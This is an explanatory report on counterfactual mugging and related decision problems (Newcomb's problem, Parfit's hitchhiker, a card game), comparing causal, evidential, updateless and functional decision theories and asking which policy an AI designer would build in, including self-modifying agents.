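# Should AI agents be built to pay in counterfactual dilemmas? The dispute between academic decision theory and alignment research

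## What is a counterfactual dilemma, and what does it mean to pay?

A counterfactual dilemma is a decision problem in which someone asks an agent to accept a sure loss, on the grounds that agents disposed to accept it would have gained if chance had gone the other way. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post of the same name on the forum LessWrong. Many academic decision theorists, the philosophers and economists who study what makes a choice rational, think that an agent who accepts the loss makes a mistake. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, think that accepting it is plainly right. The disagreement matters in practice because the designer of an AI system has some influence over whether it will accept such losses.

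In Nesov's case, Omega, a being that is very good at predicting what people will do, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega never lies. Nothing else depends on your answer, and you will never meet Omega again. You had no chance to commit to paying beforehand, because you first heard of the game when Omega announced the result.

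"Paying" means handing over the $100 at that point, with the coin already on the table showing tails. The case for doing so starts from how things stood before the toss. Someone who would pay on tails had an even chance of gaining $10,000 and an even chance of losing $100:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Someone who would refuse had an expected gain of $0, since no money changes hands whichever way the coin lands. Judged ex ante (before the result is known), paying is much better. After tails, paying costs $100 for certain, refusing costs nothing, and neither choice will bring the $10,000.

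### Acts, policies and priors

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. −$100 is the value of an *act*, what the agent does on one particular occasion, while $4,950 is the value of a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In counterfactual mugging, the agent might observe heads or tails but has a choice only on tails, so it has only two possible policies, paying if asked and refusing if asked.

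The two figures also rest on different probabilities. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before it makes the observations in question. Here, the prior gives heads and tails one half each. *Updating* means revising those probabilities to account for the observation. An agent that updates on seeing tails lowers the probability of heads from one half to zero, so it no longer counts the $10,000 in its calculation. The dispute is over which evaluation should determine what the agent does.

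The remaining ingredient is the *predictor*, whoever or whatever forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs by that forecast. Omega doesn't have to be very accurate for paying to have the higher expected value. Suppose it forecasts correctly with probability R, for payers and refusers alike. Before the coin is tossed, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × R × $10,000 − $50, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × (1 − R) × $10,000, because Omega will sometimes mistake a refuser for a payer and reward it. Paying is worth more when R exceeds 0.505, which is only slightly better than chance.

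### Why the two standard theories refuse

Academic decision theory has two main candidates for a theory of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Both hold that an agent should maximise expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how probable each would be if the agent acted in a given way. They differ over the word "if". Written as sums, the definitions that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give for the two theories come to this:

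EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest value of Σ P(*o* | *x*, *a*) × U(*o*)

CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest value of Σ P(*o* | *x*, do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is one of the available acts, *x* is everything the agent has observed so far, *o* is a possible outcome, and U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. P(*o* | *x*, *a*) is the probability of *o* given that the agent has observed *x* and performs *a*. The "do" in the second formula comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To compute with do(*a*), the agent sets its own act to *a* in its model of the world and recalculates only the things that the act causes.

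An EDT agent judges an act by how good the news would be that it had performed it, and a CDT agent judges an act by what it would cause. The two judgments usually agree, but they differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* mentions medical cases in which one underlying condition produces both a habit and an illness. Indulging the habit is then bad news about one's health, although giving it up would not cure the condition.

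This difference between CDT and EDT doesn't matter in counterfactual mugging. Here *x* is "the coin came up tails and Omega is asking for $100". Given *x*, paying is certain to lose the agent $100 and refusing loses it nothing, so both sums equal −100 for paying and 0 for refusing. The two theories would treat the correlation between the agent's choice and Omega's prediction differently, but the prediction affects the payoff only on heads, which has probability zero given *x*. CDT and EDT are both *updateful*, meaning that an agent following either of them evaluates its acts only after conditioning on everything it has seen, and this is enough to make it refuse.

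The rival approach is to choose the policy with the highest expected value under the prior, then follow it whatever one observes. This is updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that the name refers to agents choosing a policy before they update on their observations. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, is closely related. An updateless agent pays because the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing.

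### Newcomb's problem and its relatives

Counterfactual mugging derives from an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), Nozick's point was that two seemingly valid lines of reasoning give opposite answers.

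If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. For two-boxing it is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change a prediction already made. If *p* is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. So the CDT agent takes both, the predictor foresees this, and the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

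In the transparent version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The predictor has put in the million only if it forecast that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the $1,000 behind. If the agent does see two full boxes, EDT now agrees with CDT that it should take both, because that yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 and the choice is no longer evidence about anything the agent has yet to learn. An updateless agent instead compares what each policy is worth on average before it sees the boxes. Leaving the $1,000 whenever both boxes are full is worth about $990,000, against $11,000 for always taking both boxes, so it takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that most people who consider the case favour two-boxing, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls FDT's recommendation insane.

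Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the bargain but can detect a lie with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent also refuses, since being $1,000 poorer would be bad news and the rescue is already certain. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver most likely leaves them in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the transparent Newcomb problem with a different story, in which the rescue replaces the million dollars. They find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver and yet take both boxes. They suspect the difference comes from the framing, because the hitchhiker who keeps her money is cheating someone who saved her life.

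| Problem, at the moment of choice | CDT | EDT | Updateless agent | Where the updateless agent's gain falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, contents of the opaque box unknown | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box | In the actual world: the opaque box is probably full |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes seen to be full | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | In the actual world: it walks away with the million |
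| Parfit's hitchhiker, already in the city | Refuses | Refuses | Pays $1,000 | In the actual world: it is alive |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays $100 | Only in the world where the coin came up heads |

In the bottom row, unlike the others, the payer gains nothing in the world it knows it is in. A hitchhiker who pays loses money, but she is in the city because she is the sort of person who pays. If she were a refuser, she would almost certainly not be there. Omega, however, asks for the $100 every time the coin lands tails, whatever it has predicted, so refusers get the request as often as payers do and are $100 better off after tails.

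Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes all-upside cases from mixed-upside cases in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In an all-upside case, an agent that reasons from its earlier standpoint does better in the situation it is actually in. Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case, in which the gains go to other possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes in. Demski adds that the claim of higher expected value in such cases is "quite subjective", because it depends entirely on the prior. He also notes that a decision theory can succeed in all-upside cases without handling mixed-upside ones. Someone can therefore consistently accept the argument for paying in the hitchhiker case and refuse to pay the $100 in counterfactual mugging.

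A counterfactual dilemma can arise without a being like Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how Alice thinks, then states his probability that the card is High, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. If the card is Low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, a hidden card must be High, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws High, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob can only assign a probability of one half, and she loses 25 cents every game. Keeping a Low card hidden is the equivalent of paying. Alice loses 25 cents that she could have saved by showing the card, because the same policy would have reduced her loss if she had drawn High.

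### What the case assumes

Nesov stipulated that Omega is honest, so the agent can't dismiss the request as a probable swindle. He added in a postscript that the coin is deterministic, which removes one reason for paying. Some physicists hold that every quantum event splits the world into branches, and a reader who believes this might pay for the sake of a real copy in another branch who gets the $10,000. With a deterministic coin, the toss lands tails in practically every branch. The coin is still fair in the sense the argument needs, because before the toss the agent had no reason to think either side more likely.

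The agent must also be sure that it is not a simulation. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that a nearly perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem could work only by simulating the agent's thoughts, and that the simulated agent could not tell itself apart from the original. A CDT agent should then take one box, since it may be the simulation, whose choice causes the predictor to put the million in the opaque box or leave it out. Similarly, if Omega makes its prediction on heads by simulating someone who hears "tails", then anyone who hears "tails" might be the simulation, and paying might cause Omega to give the real agent the $10,000. That is a good reason to pay, but it is a causal reason, and it removes the dilemma because the agent can no longer trust the news that the coin came up tails. The dispute concerns an agent that knows the coin came up tails.

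Dollars represent utility throughout. This simplification is harmless here because the ex ante case for paying holds as long as gaining $10,000 would help the agent more than losing $100 would hurt it.

The choice of prior matters more. A reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and one of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so refusing is better when *p* is above about one third. Another reader replied that the problem takes Omega's presence as given. This follows the usual convention, in which the prior includes the rules of the game and leaves out only the result of the toss.

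The last assumption is that the encounter happens only once and nobody else will hear of it. Suppose Omega may come back for a second round and will base its next forecast on what the agent does today. Paying $100 now then gives the agent an even chance of $10,000 in that round, so paying is worthwhile if the chance of a second round is above 2%. A CDT agent would pay, as an ordinary investment. An EDT agent might pay even if Omega ignored its record, because paying today is evidence that it is the kind of agent that pays, and so that Omega will forecast payment next time.

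Paying also looks more like common sense when the dilemma is repeated. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described a similar puzzle in 2007, devised by a physics student named Josh von Korff. In it, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god every day, and the gods reward travellers who would have given to the beggar. Over a lifetime, the generous travellers end up visibly richer than the mean ones.

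Reputation has a similar effect. Another commenter imagined that, while you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 of his own money to buy you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery. He picks the losing ticket and asks you to repay him. Some readers felt they would owe Bob the money. Others objected that they would have to keep living next door to Bob and would want him to do the same again, and neither is true of Omega.

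## How does an updateless agent work out that it should pay?

An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses a policy before looking at what it has observed. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The agent works out how well each possible policy would do on average under the prior and picks the best one. It then looks at what it has observed and takes the action the policy assigns to it.

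McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the score of a policy *f* as

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *E* is a complete possible history, U(*E*) is how much the agent values that history, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability it gives to that history supposing it follows *f*. An agent that observes *X* performs *f*\*(*X*), where *f*\* is the policy with the highest score. Unlike the formulas for CDT and EDT, this one has no term for what the agent has observed so far. As McAllister points out, an agent that remembers *f*\* never has to calculate an expected utility again.

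In counterfactual mugging there are two policies and four possible histories. With a perfect predictor, the agent's table looks like this:

| History | Value | Probability if the policy is to pay | Probability if the policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Omega gives $10,000 | +$10,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Heads, Omega gives nothing | $0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails, the agent pays | −$100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tails, the agent keeps its money | $0 | 0 | 0.5 |

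Multiplying and adding gives the same $4,950 and $0 as before, so the entry for "tails" in the best policy is "pay". The agent sees tails, looks up the entry, and hands over $100.

The method comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which treats the agent as a piece of code, S, inside a larger program that represents the world. Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a program with two branches. With the coin labelled as in Nesov's version, the tails branch runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "pay". The heads branch runs Omega's prediction routine on S, also with the input "tails", and adds $10,000 if the routine returns "pay". The output of S on "tails" therefore affects the payoff in both branches. When the agent sees tails, it learns which input it has received, but it still cares about how the heads branch runs and gives that branch half the weight.

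An updateless agent can still learn from what it observes, as Dai's example of an urn shows. The urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. The more probability it gave to the colour drawn, the higher its score. The best policy is to state the share of red balls remaining, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. An agent that updated would give the same numbers. What the agent says after a red ball affects its score only in histories where a red ball came out, so the other histories cancel out when policies are compared. They don't cancel in counterfactual mugging, because what the agent does on tails affects what it receives on heads. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* makes the general point that an agent choosing among policies can always act as an updating agent would, but the reverse is not always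 true.

Dai's original version chose the best output for the input it had received, taking as given its beliefs about what it would do on other inputs. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* shows the flaw with an example. After a coin toss, an agent may ask for $10 or $20, but it gets nothing if it would have asked for a different sum had the coin landed the other way. If it believes it would have asked for $10 in that case, it may ask for $10 too. Dai fixed this in February 2010 by scoring whole policies. Always asking for $20 is worth $20, always asking for $10 is worth $10, and asking for different sums on the two sides of the coin is worth nothing, so the agent always asks for $20.

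The procedure takes a lot of computation. With two actions and 100 possible observations there are 2^100 policies, more than 10^30, and Dai describes an exhaustive search only to keep the explanation simple. *Embedded Agency* raises the harder problem that the agent has to foresee every situation at the start. Real agents later think of possibilities that had never occurred to them, and a policy written beforehand doesn't cover those.

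### How accurate does the predictor have to be?

Dai says only that the agent's choice must raise the chance of a matching prediction "by a sufficiently large margin". The size of the margin follows from the stakes. Let *a* be the probability that Omega predicts payment when the agent's policy is to pay, and *b* the probability that it predicts payment when the policy is to refuse. Then

EU(pay) = 0.5 × *a* × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000*a* − $50

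EU(refuse) = 0.5 × *b* × $10,000 = $5,000*b*

Paying is better when *a* − *b* is greater than 0.01. If Omega is right equally often about payers and refusers, this means its accuracy must exceed 0.505, the threshold given earlier.

For a fair coin, a request of C dollars and a reward of G dollars, paying is the better policy only if Omega's accuracy exceeds 1/2 + C/(2G). The threshold is low in Nesov's case because the reward is much larger than the request. If Omega offered only $200 against a request for $100, it would have to be right more than 75% of the time. If it offered $100 against $100, the agent would have no reason to prefer paying even if Omega predicted perfectly.

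The predictor's overall record can be misleading, because the case for paying depends on whether the prediction would have been different if the agent's policy had been different. Suppose 99% of people pay, and the predictor simply predicts payment for everybody. It is right 99% of the time, but *a* and *b* are both 1, so refusing is worth $5,000 and paying is worth $4,950.

### Drawing the problem as a game

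The calculation is only as clear as that last "if". One way to make that condition precise is to specify in advance every place where the agent's choice takes effect. Extensive-form games are a standard tool for this in game theory. In *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor cousin_it (2014) proposed using them for updateless agents.

An extensive-form game is a tree that branches wherever chance or a player moves and ends in payoffs. If a player can't tell two points in the tree apart, they belong to the same *information set*, and the player's strategy must prescribe the same move at both. With a single player, a strategy is a policy in the sense used here, and the best one has the highest average payoff calculated from the root of the tree, before chance has moved.

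Nesov's story doesn't quite fit an ordinary tree, where payoffs depend only on the path that play has taken. On heads the agent makes no move, yet its payoff depends on what it would have done on tails. The fix is to add a point to the heads branch where Omega makes its prediction, and to put that point in the same information set as the agent's real choice on tails. A single move then applies at both points, so "pay" leads to $10,000 on heads and a loss of $100 on tails.

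Game theorists usually also require subgame perfection, meaning that a strategy must be optimal in every part of the game that could be played as a separate game. LessWrong describes UDT as dropping this requirement. Suppose a woman threatens to hunt down and beat up anyone who steals from her. If potential thieves believe her, she rarely has to do it. But once a theft has happened, carrying out the threat only leaves her worse off, so subgame perfection rules out following through. An updateless agent may follow through, provided that thefts from people who do so are rare enough. If we treat what happens after tails as a separate game, subgame perfection likewise requires the agent to refuse to pay Omega.

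A critic of paying can accept all of this arithmetic and still object to the tree. The tree puts the prediction and the real choice in one information set, so the agent can't tell them apart, but Nesov's agent knows that the coin came up tails and that the request is real. On the repaired tree, even an agent that updates would pay, just as it would if it might be Omega's simulation. This agrees with *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, which describes ordinary expected utility maximisation as UDT restricted to single-player games with perfect recall, meaning that the player never forgets anything. In a similar case about blackmail, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* says only that the updateless agent acts *as if* it couldn't tell the real demand from the blackmailer's prediction of it. The tree makes the updateless calculation exact, but it can't show that an agent that knows the difference should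 act that way.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

The tree also relies on someone having marked the places where the agent's choice takes effect, and a general theory needs a rule for finding them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been working on one before Dai's post, under the name timeless decision theory (TDT). *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) extends the causal diagrams that a CDT agent might use so that they also represent computations, and the agent counts itself as one of those computations. If two machines run the same computation, an agent that chooses the computation's output chooses for both. A TDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

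An agent using timeless decision theory (TDT) does not pay in counterfactual mugging. In July 2009, in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, Yudkowsky described a version with $1,000 at stake against $1,000,000. He thought paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, because an agent that expected many such problems would rewrite itself to pay. But he had no general theory that produced that answer. By the time Omega asks for the $1,000, a TDT agent has updated on the coin and assigns zero probability to receiving the $1,000,000.

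According to a comment under *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, Nesov claimed that one could set TDT up by hand to pay, though others doubted it. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging: Alien Abduction Edition* explains that this can be done by drawing the agent's diagram so that it explicitly includes the counterfactual world, but concedes that TDT doesn't naturally lead to paying. If the person drawing the diagram has to put the heads world back in after the agent has ruled it out, most of the justification for paying comes from outside the theory.

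According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai published his alternative on 13 August 2009, five months after Nesov posed the problem. It was not called "updateless" until later. Dai explained that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing TDT soon, and that he had tried to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own.

A CDT agent would have to change in two ways before it would pay. It would have to ignore the result of the coin toss, and it would have to treat Omega's prediction as depending on its own choice in some sense that isn't causal. LessWrong's account includes a case that separates the two. Suppose Omega bases its prediction on a scan of the agent, and the agent can commit to paying after the scan but before it learns how the coin landed. An EDT agent commits, assuming it regards its decision as good evidence about what the scan shows. A CDT agent doesn't, because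 nothing it does now can change a scan that already exists. So a CDT agent that only ignored the result of the toss would still refuse to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence* and build functional decision theory on it. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Their example is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the world, each adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither calculator affects the other, yet both show 7,336, and someone who sees one display can infer the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and making one green would leave the other pink. Causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a clerk who copies down a calculator's display writes something that depends on the sum both causally and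 subjunctively.

An FDT agent treats a good predictor as a second calculator. Put in the same form as the definitions of CDT and EDT, and leaving out some of the function's inputs, the theory is:

FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest value of Σ P(*o* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)) × U(*o*)

A CDT agent updates its beliefs on *x* and then imagines changing its physical act, whereas an FDT agent imagines changing the output that its decision function gives for the input *x*, along with everything that subjunctively depends on that output. The FDT agent uses *x* to identify which output it is choosing, but not to rule out the branches where something else happened. In counterfactual mugging, *x* is "tails, and Omega is asking". Setting the output for that input to "pay" changes what the agent does on tails and what Omega predicts on heads, each with probability one half. With a perfect predictor,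 the expected value of paying is again $4,950, so the agent pays.

Under this formula, the agent chooses one output at a time, as in Dai's first version. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent considers whole policies, which makes a difference in some problems with several agents.

### What does it mean to suppose that a function gives a different answer?

The weak point in FDT is the word "do", which requires the agent to suppose that its decision function returns a particular output. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the function returns "refuse" on some input, supposing that it returns "pay" is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something other than 7,336. Philosophers call such suppositions *counterpossibles*, and alignment researchers usually call them *logical counterfactuals*. A CDT agent can use Pearl's work to compute the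 effects of changing an act, given a diagram of what causes what, and to get such a diagram from observation and experiment. Nobody has an equally good account of how to work out what would follow if a mathematical fact were different.

Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that takes any mathematical statement and returns what the world would be like if the statement were true. They acknowledge that they couldn't define one, so in their formula the agent receives a correct diagram of what depends on what. They describe working out such diagrams from evidence as "perhaps the largest open problem" for functional decision theory (FDT). In the theory's defence, they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the supposition may be contradictory. They add that an FDT agent only has to answer narrow questions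 about how other people's predictions would change.

*Embedded Agency* gives an example of what can go wrong without a good account. An agent that can read its own source code must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". Suppose a proof of it existed. The agent would find the proof and take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would guarantee that the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that about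 a statement, one can prove the statement itself. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

Dai's version has a gap in the same place. He assumed the agent has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities for the consequences of its outputs, and he called handling mathematical uncertainty an open problem. Soares, as quoted on LessWrong, said that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's diagrams and instead hopes for something closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on its own output under a probability distribution that covers mathematical facts.

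The gap doesn't matter in counterfactual mugging, because Nesov stipulates how the prediction varies with the choice. It matters when a predictor uses a rough model of the agent, or statistics about similar agents, and it is unclear whether the predictor is computing the same function as the agent. This is why the philosopher William MacAskill argues that FDT is often indeterminate. A designer of an FDT agent would have to settle such cases, and the published theory doesn't say how.

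### The card game

The card game in *Embedded Agency* shows that the structure of counterfactual mugging can arise with nobody forecasting the agent's choice in advance. Alice, as before, may show Bob her card or hide it, and she loses *p*² dollars if he then gives probability *p* to its being High. Bob has his own penalty for being wrong, which makes it best for him to state what he really believes. Alice has two possible observations and two actions, so there are four policies. If Bob knows which one she follows, her losses are:

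| Alice's policy | Loss with a High card | Loss with a Low card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both cards | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show Low, hide High | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Show High, hide Low | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Show both cards | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |

The last three give the same result because in each of them Bob learns exactly which card Alice has, whether or not she shows it. His probability *p* averages one half whatever she does. But her loss grows with the square of *p*, so she loses less on average when *p* is always one half than when it is equally likely to be zero or one.

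If Alice updates, she shows her Low cards and loses an average of 50 cents a game. An updateless Alice hides them, which loses her 25 cents when her card is Low but saves her 75 cents when it is High. Her average gain from hiding them is 0.5 × $0.75 − 0.5 × $0.25, or 25 cents a game.

Bob doesn't need to scan or simulate Alice, and he speaks only after she has acted. When he sees a hidden card, he only has to ask himself what she would have done with a Low one. Anyone who says "nothing to report" whenever that is true, and otherwise stays silent, faces the same problem if the listener knows their habits.

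But Bob has to know Alice fairly well. Suppose he can tell with accuracy R whether she hides both cards or shows only Low ones, and is always confident in his reading. Hiding both cards then costs her 0.25R + (1 − R) dollars on average, because if Bob misreads her, he assumes every hidden card is High. Showing only Low cards costs her 0.5[R + 0.25(1 − R)] dollars on average. Hiding both costs less only when R is above 7/9, or about 78%, which is much higher than the 50.5% accuracy Omega needs.

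## What would a designer build if they believed each theory?

Unlike Alice, who has to find a good policy for herself, an AI system gets its policy from whoever builds it. Suppose the builder finishes the code before anyone has seen Omega's coin, and Omega forecasts the system's choice by reading that code. A system that pays is then worth $4,950 to the builder, and one that refuses is worth nothing. This calculation doesn't depend on updateless reasoning. Writing the code helps cause the forecast, so a designer who accepts CDT and wants the system to make money will build one that pays. The same designer would keep the $100 if Omega asked them for it in person after the coin landed tails.

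This is the designer's argument, and it works equally well whether the designer codes the behaviour or trains it in. It explains how people can agree on what to build even if they disagree about what is rational once the coin lands tails. LessWrong calls CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent here, because an agent following either would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand to pay, yet refuses after tails. A more familiar example is someone who plans on Monday to save Friday's wages but spends them on Friday, because rewards look much bigger to them when they are near. That person's priorities change during the week, whereas in counterfactual mugging only the agent's information changes.

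The argument applies to threats as well as offers. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Soares and Fallenstein, describes a rich AI system that trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the system's behaviour perfectly from its code has written a virus that will crash the market, costing him and the system at least $150 million each. Once he releases the virus, the system has a day to stop it by sending him $100 million. He will release it only if he is sure that the system will pay. A CDT agent would pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the researcher releases the virus. But a designer who applied CDT before the researcher saw the code would build a system that refuses to pay, and the researcher would not release the virus.

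DiGiovanni doubts that this shows anything about the agent that faces the choice. *Against dynamic consistency* describes a Newcomb-style case in which the earlier self wins because someone predicts that the later self will take one box, though the later self gains nothing by doing so. If the earlier self's intention fixes what happens, the later self has nothing left to decide. A designer who fixes an AI's behaviour is in the same position as the earlier self. The designer's argument can therefore be sound without showing that an agent still free to choose ought to pay, since a powerful enough being could make it worthwhile to build almost any kind of agent, including a foolish one.

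### How far does the agreement reach?

The designer assumed that Omega reads the finished code and that nobody has seen the coin. The following example, which is original to this report, changes these assumptions one at a time.

A designer builds one AI, which will face counterfactual mugging once, at Nesov's stakes. The designer must choose between a payer and a refuser, and nobody can alter the AI afterwards. The designer cares only about how much money the AI ends up with. Omega's forecasts are right 99% of the time for either design.

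- **Version A:** Omega reads the finished AI's code. Nobody has seen the coin.
- **Version B:** Omega studied the designer before the AI existed and forecast which design they would choose. It never looks at the code. Nobody has seen the coin.
- **Version C:** The designer already knows that the coin fell tails. If it had fallen heads, Omega would have given the AI $10,000 on forecasting that this designer, on learning of tails, would build a payer.

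In version A, the calculation is the same for all three designers:

Payer: 0.5 × 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,900

Refuser: 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50

In version B, Omega has already made its forecast when the designer starts work. Let *q* be the probability that Omega forecast a payer. A CDT designer treats *q* as the same whatever they build, so a payer is worth $5,000*q* − $50 and a refuser is worth $5,000*q*. The refuser is worth $50 more for every value of *q*, just as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is always $1,000 better. An EDT designer treats the choice as evidence about the forecast. Whichever agent they build, there is a 99% chance that Omega forecast it correctly, so a payer is again worth $4,900 and a refuser $50.

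In version C, both of these designers have updated on tails, so they expect a payer to lose $100 and a refuser to lose nothing. An updateless designer still evaluates the policy "build a payer on learning of tails" from before the toss, when it is worth $4,900 and building a refuser is worth $50.

| | CDT designer | EDT designer | Updateless designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Omega reads the code, coin unseen | Builds a payer | Builds a payer | Builds a payer |
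| B: Omega forecast the design beforehand, coin unseen | Builds a refuser | Builds a payer | Builds a payer |
| C: designer knows the coin fell tails | Builds a refuser | Builds a refuser | Builds a payer |

Two of these verdicts need further assumptions. The EDT designer builds a payer in version B only if their choice of design is still evidence about the forecast. If they already know every inclination of theirs that Omega detected, the choice gives them no further evidence, and they build a refuser. Besides ignoring the toss, the updateless designer must treat Omega's forecast as depending on their choice, as FDT does.

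*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* reaches matching conclusions about an agent that redesigns itself. If Omega made its prediction before the agent changed, an agent that started from CDT refuses to pay, while one that started from EDT can still pay, as in the earlier case of the scan. If Omega arrives before the agent has changed, neither has a reason to pay.

A designer may not know whether version A or version B applies. Let *s* be the probability that Omega will read the code. For a CDT designer, a payer is $4,850 better than a refuser if Omega reads the code and $50 worse if it doesn't. Building a payer is therefore worthwhile if

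*s* × $4,850 > (1 − *s*) × $50

which holds when *s* is greater than 1/98, or about 1%. At these stakes, a CDT designer who needs one rule for both versions will almost always choose to pay. If the AI will be able to tell the versions apart, however, the designer can do slightly better by having it pay in version A and refuse in version B.

### Son-of-CDT

An AI that can rewrite its own code or build a successor may later be in the designer's position itself. Researchers call the decision procedure that a CDT agent would then install "Son-of-CDT".

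Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent can modify itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, both copies can modify themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4.

At time 1, the CDT agent sees that the copy will match whatever it turns itself into. If it becomes a cooperator, both will cooperate and it will get 2 instead of 1, so it stops following CDT. Now suppose it misses that chance and reconsiders at time 3. Its goals are the same, but the copy already exists, so nothing the agent does to itself will affect it. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so the agent leaves itself as it is and defects.

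In general, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time *t* will make itself act from then on in whatever way is best according to the causal relations that held at *t*. The rewritten agent does well in every Newcomb-like problem that starts after *t*, but does as badly as CDT in problems that started earlier.

A decision theory is *reflectively consistent* if an agent that follows it would keep it when free to choose any decision procedure. Philosophers have also called such theories "self-recommending". CDT isn't reflectively consistent, and Soares and Fallenstein think EDT is unstable for similar reasons. An updateless agent avoids this instability because it already acts on the policy it would have committed to. To keep avoiding it, the agent must keep using its original prior however much it learns.

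Alignment researchers care about this because, if an AI has a motive to replace its decision procedure, its designers need to know what the replacement will be and whether their safeguards will survive. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties of agents persist through such changes, under the name "tiling", and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT. LessWrong's account adds that self-modification is itself risky, which is a reason to get the decision procedure right the first time.

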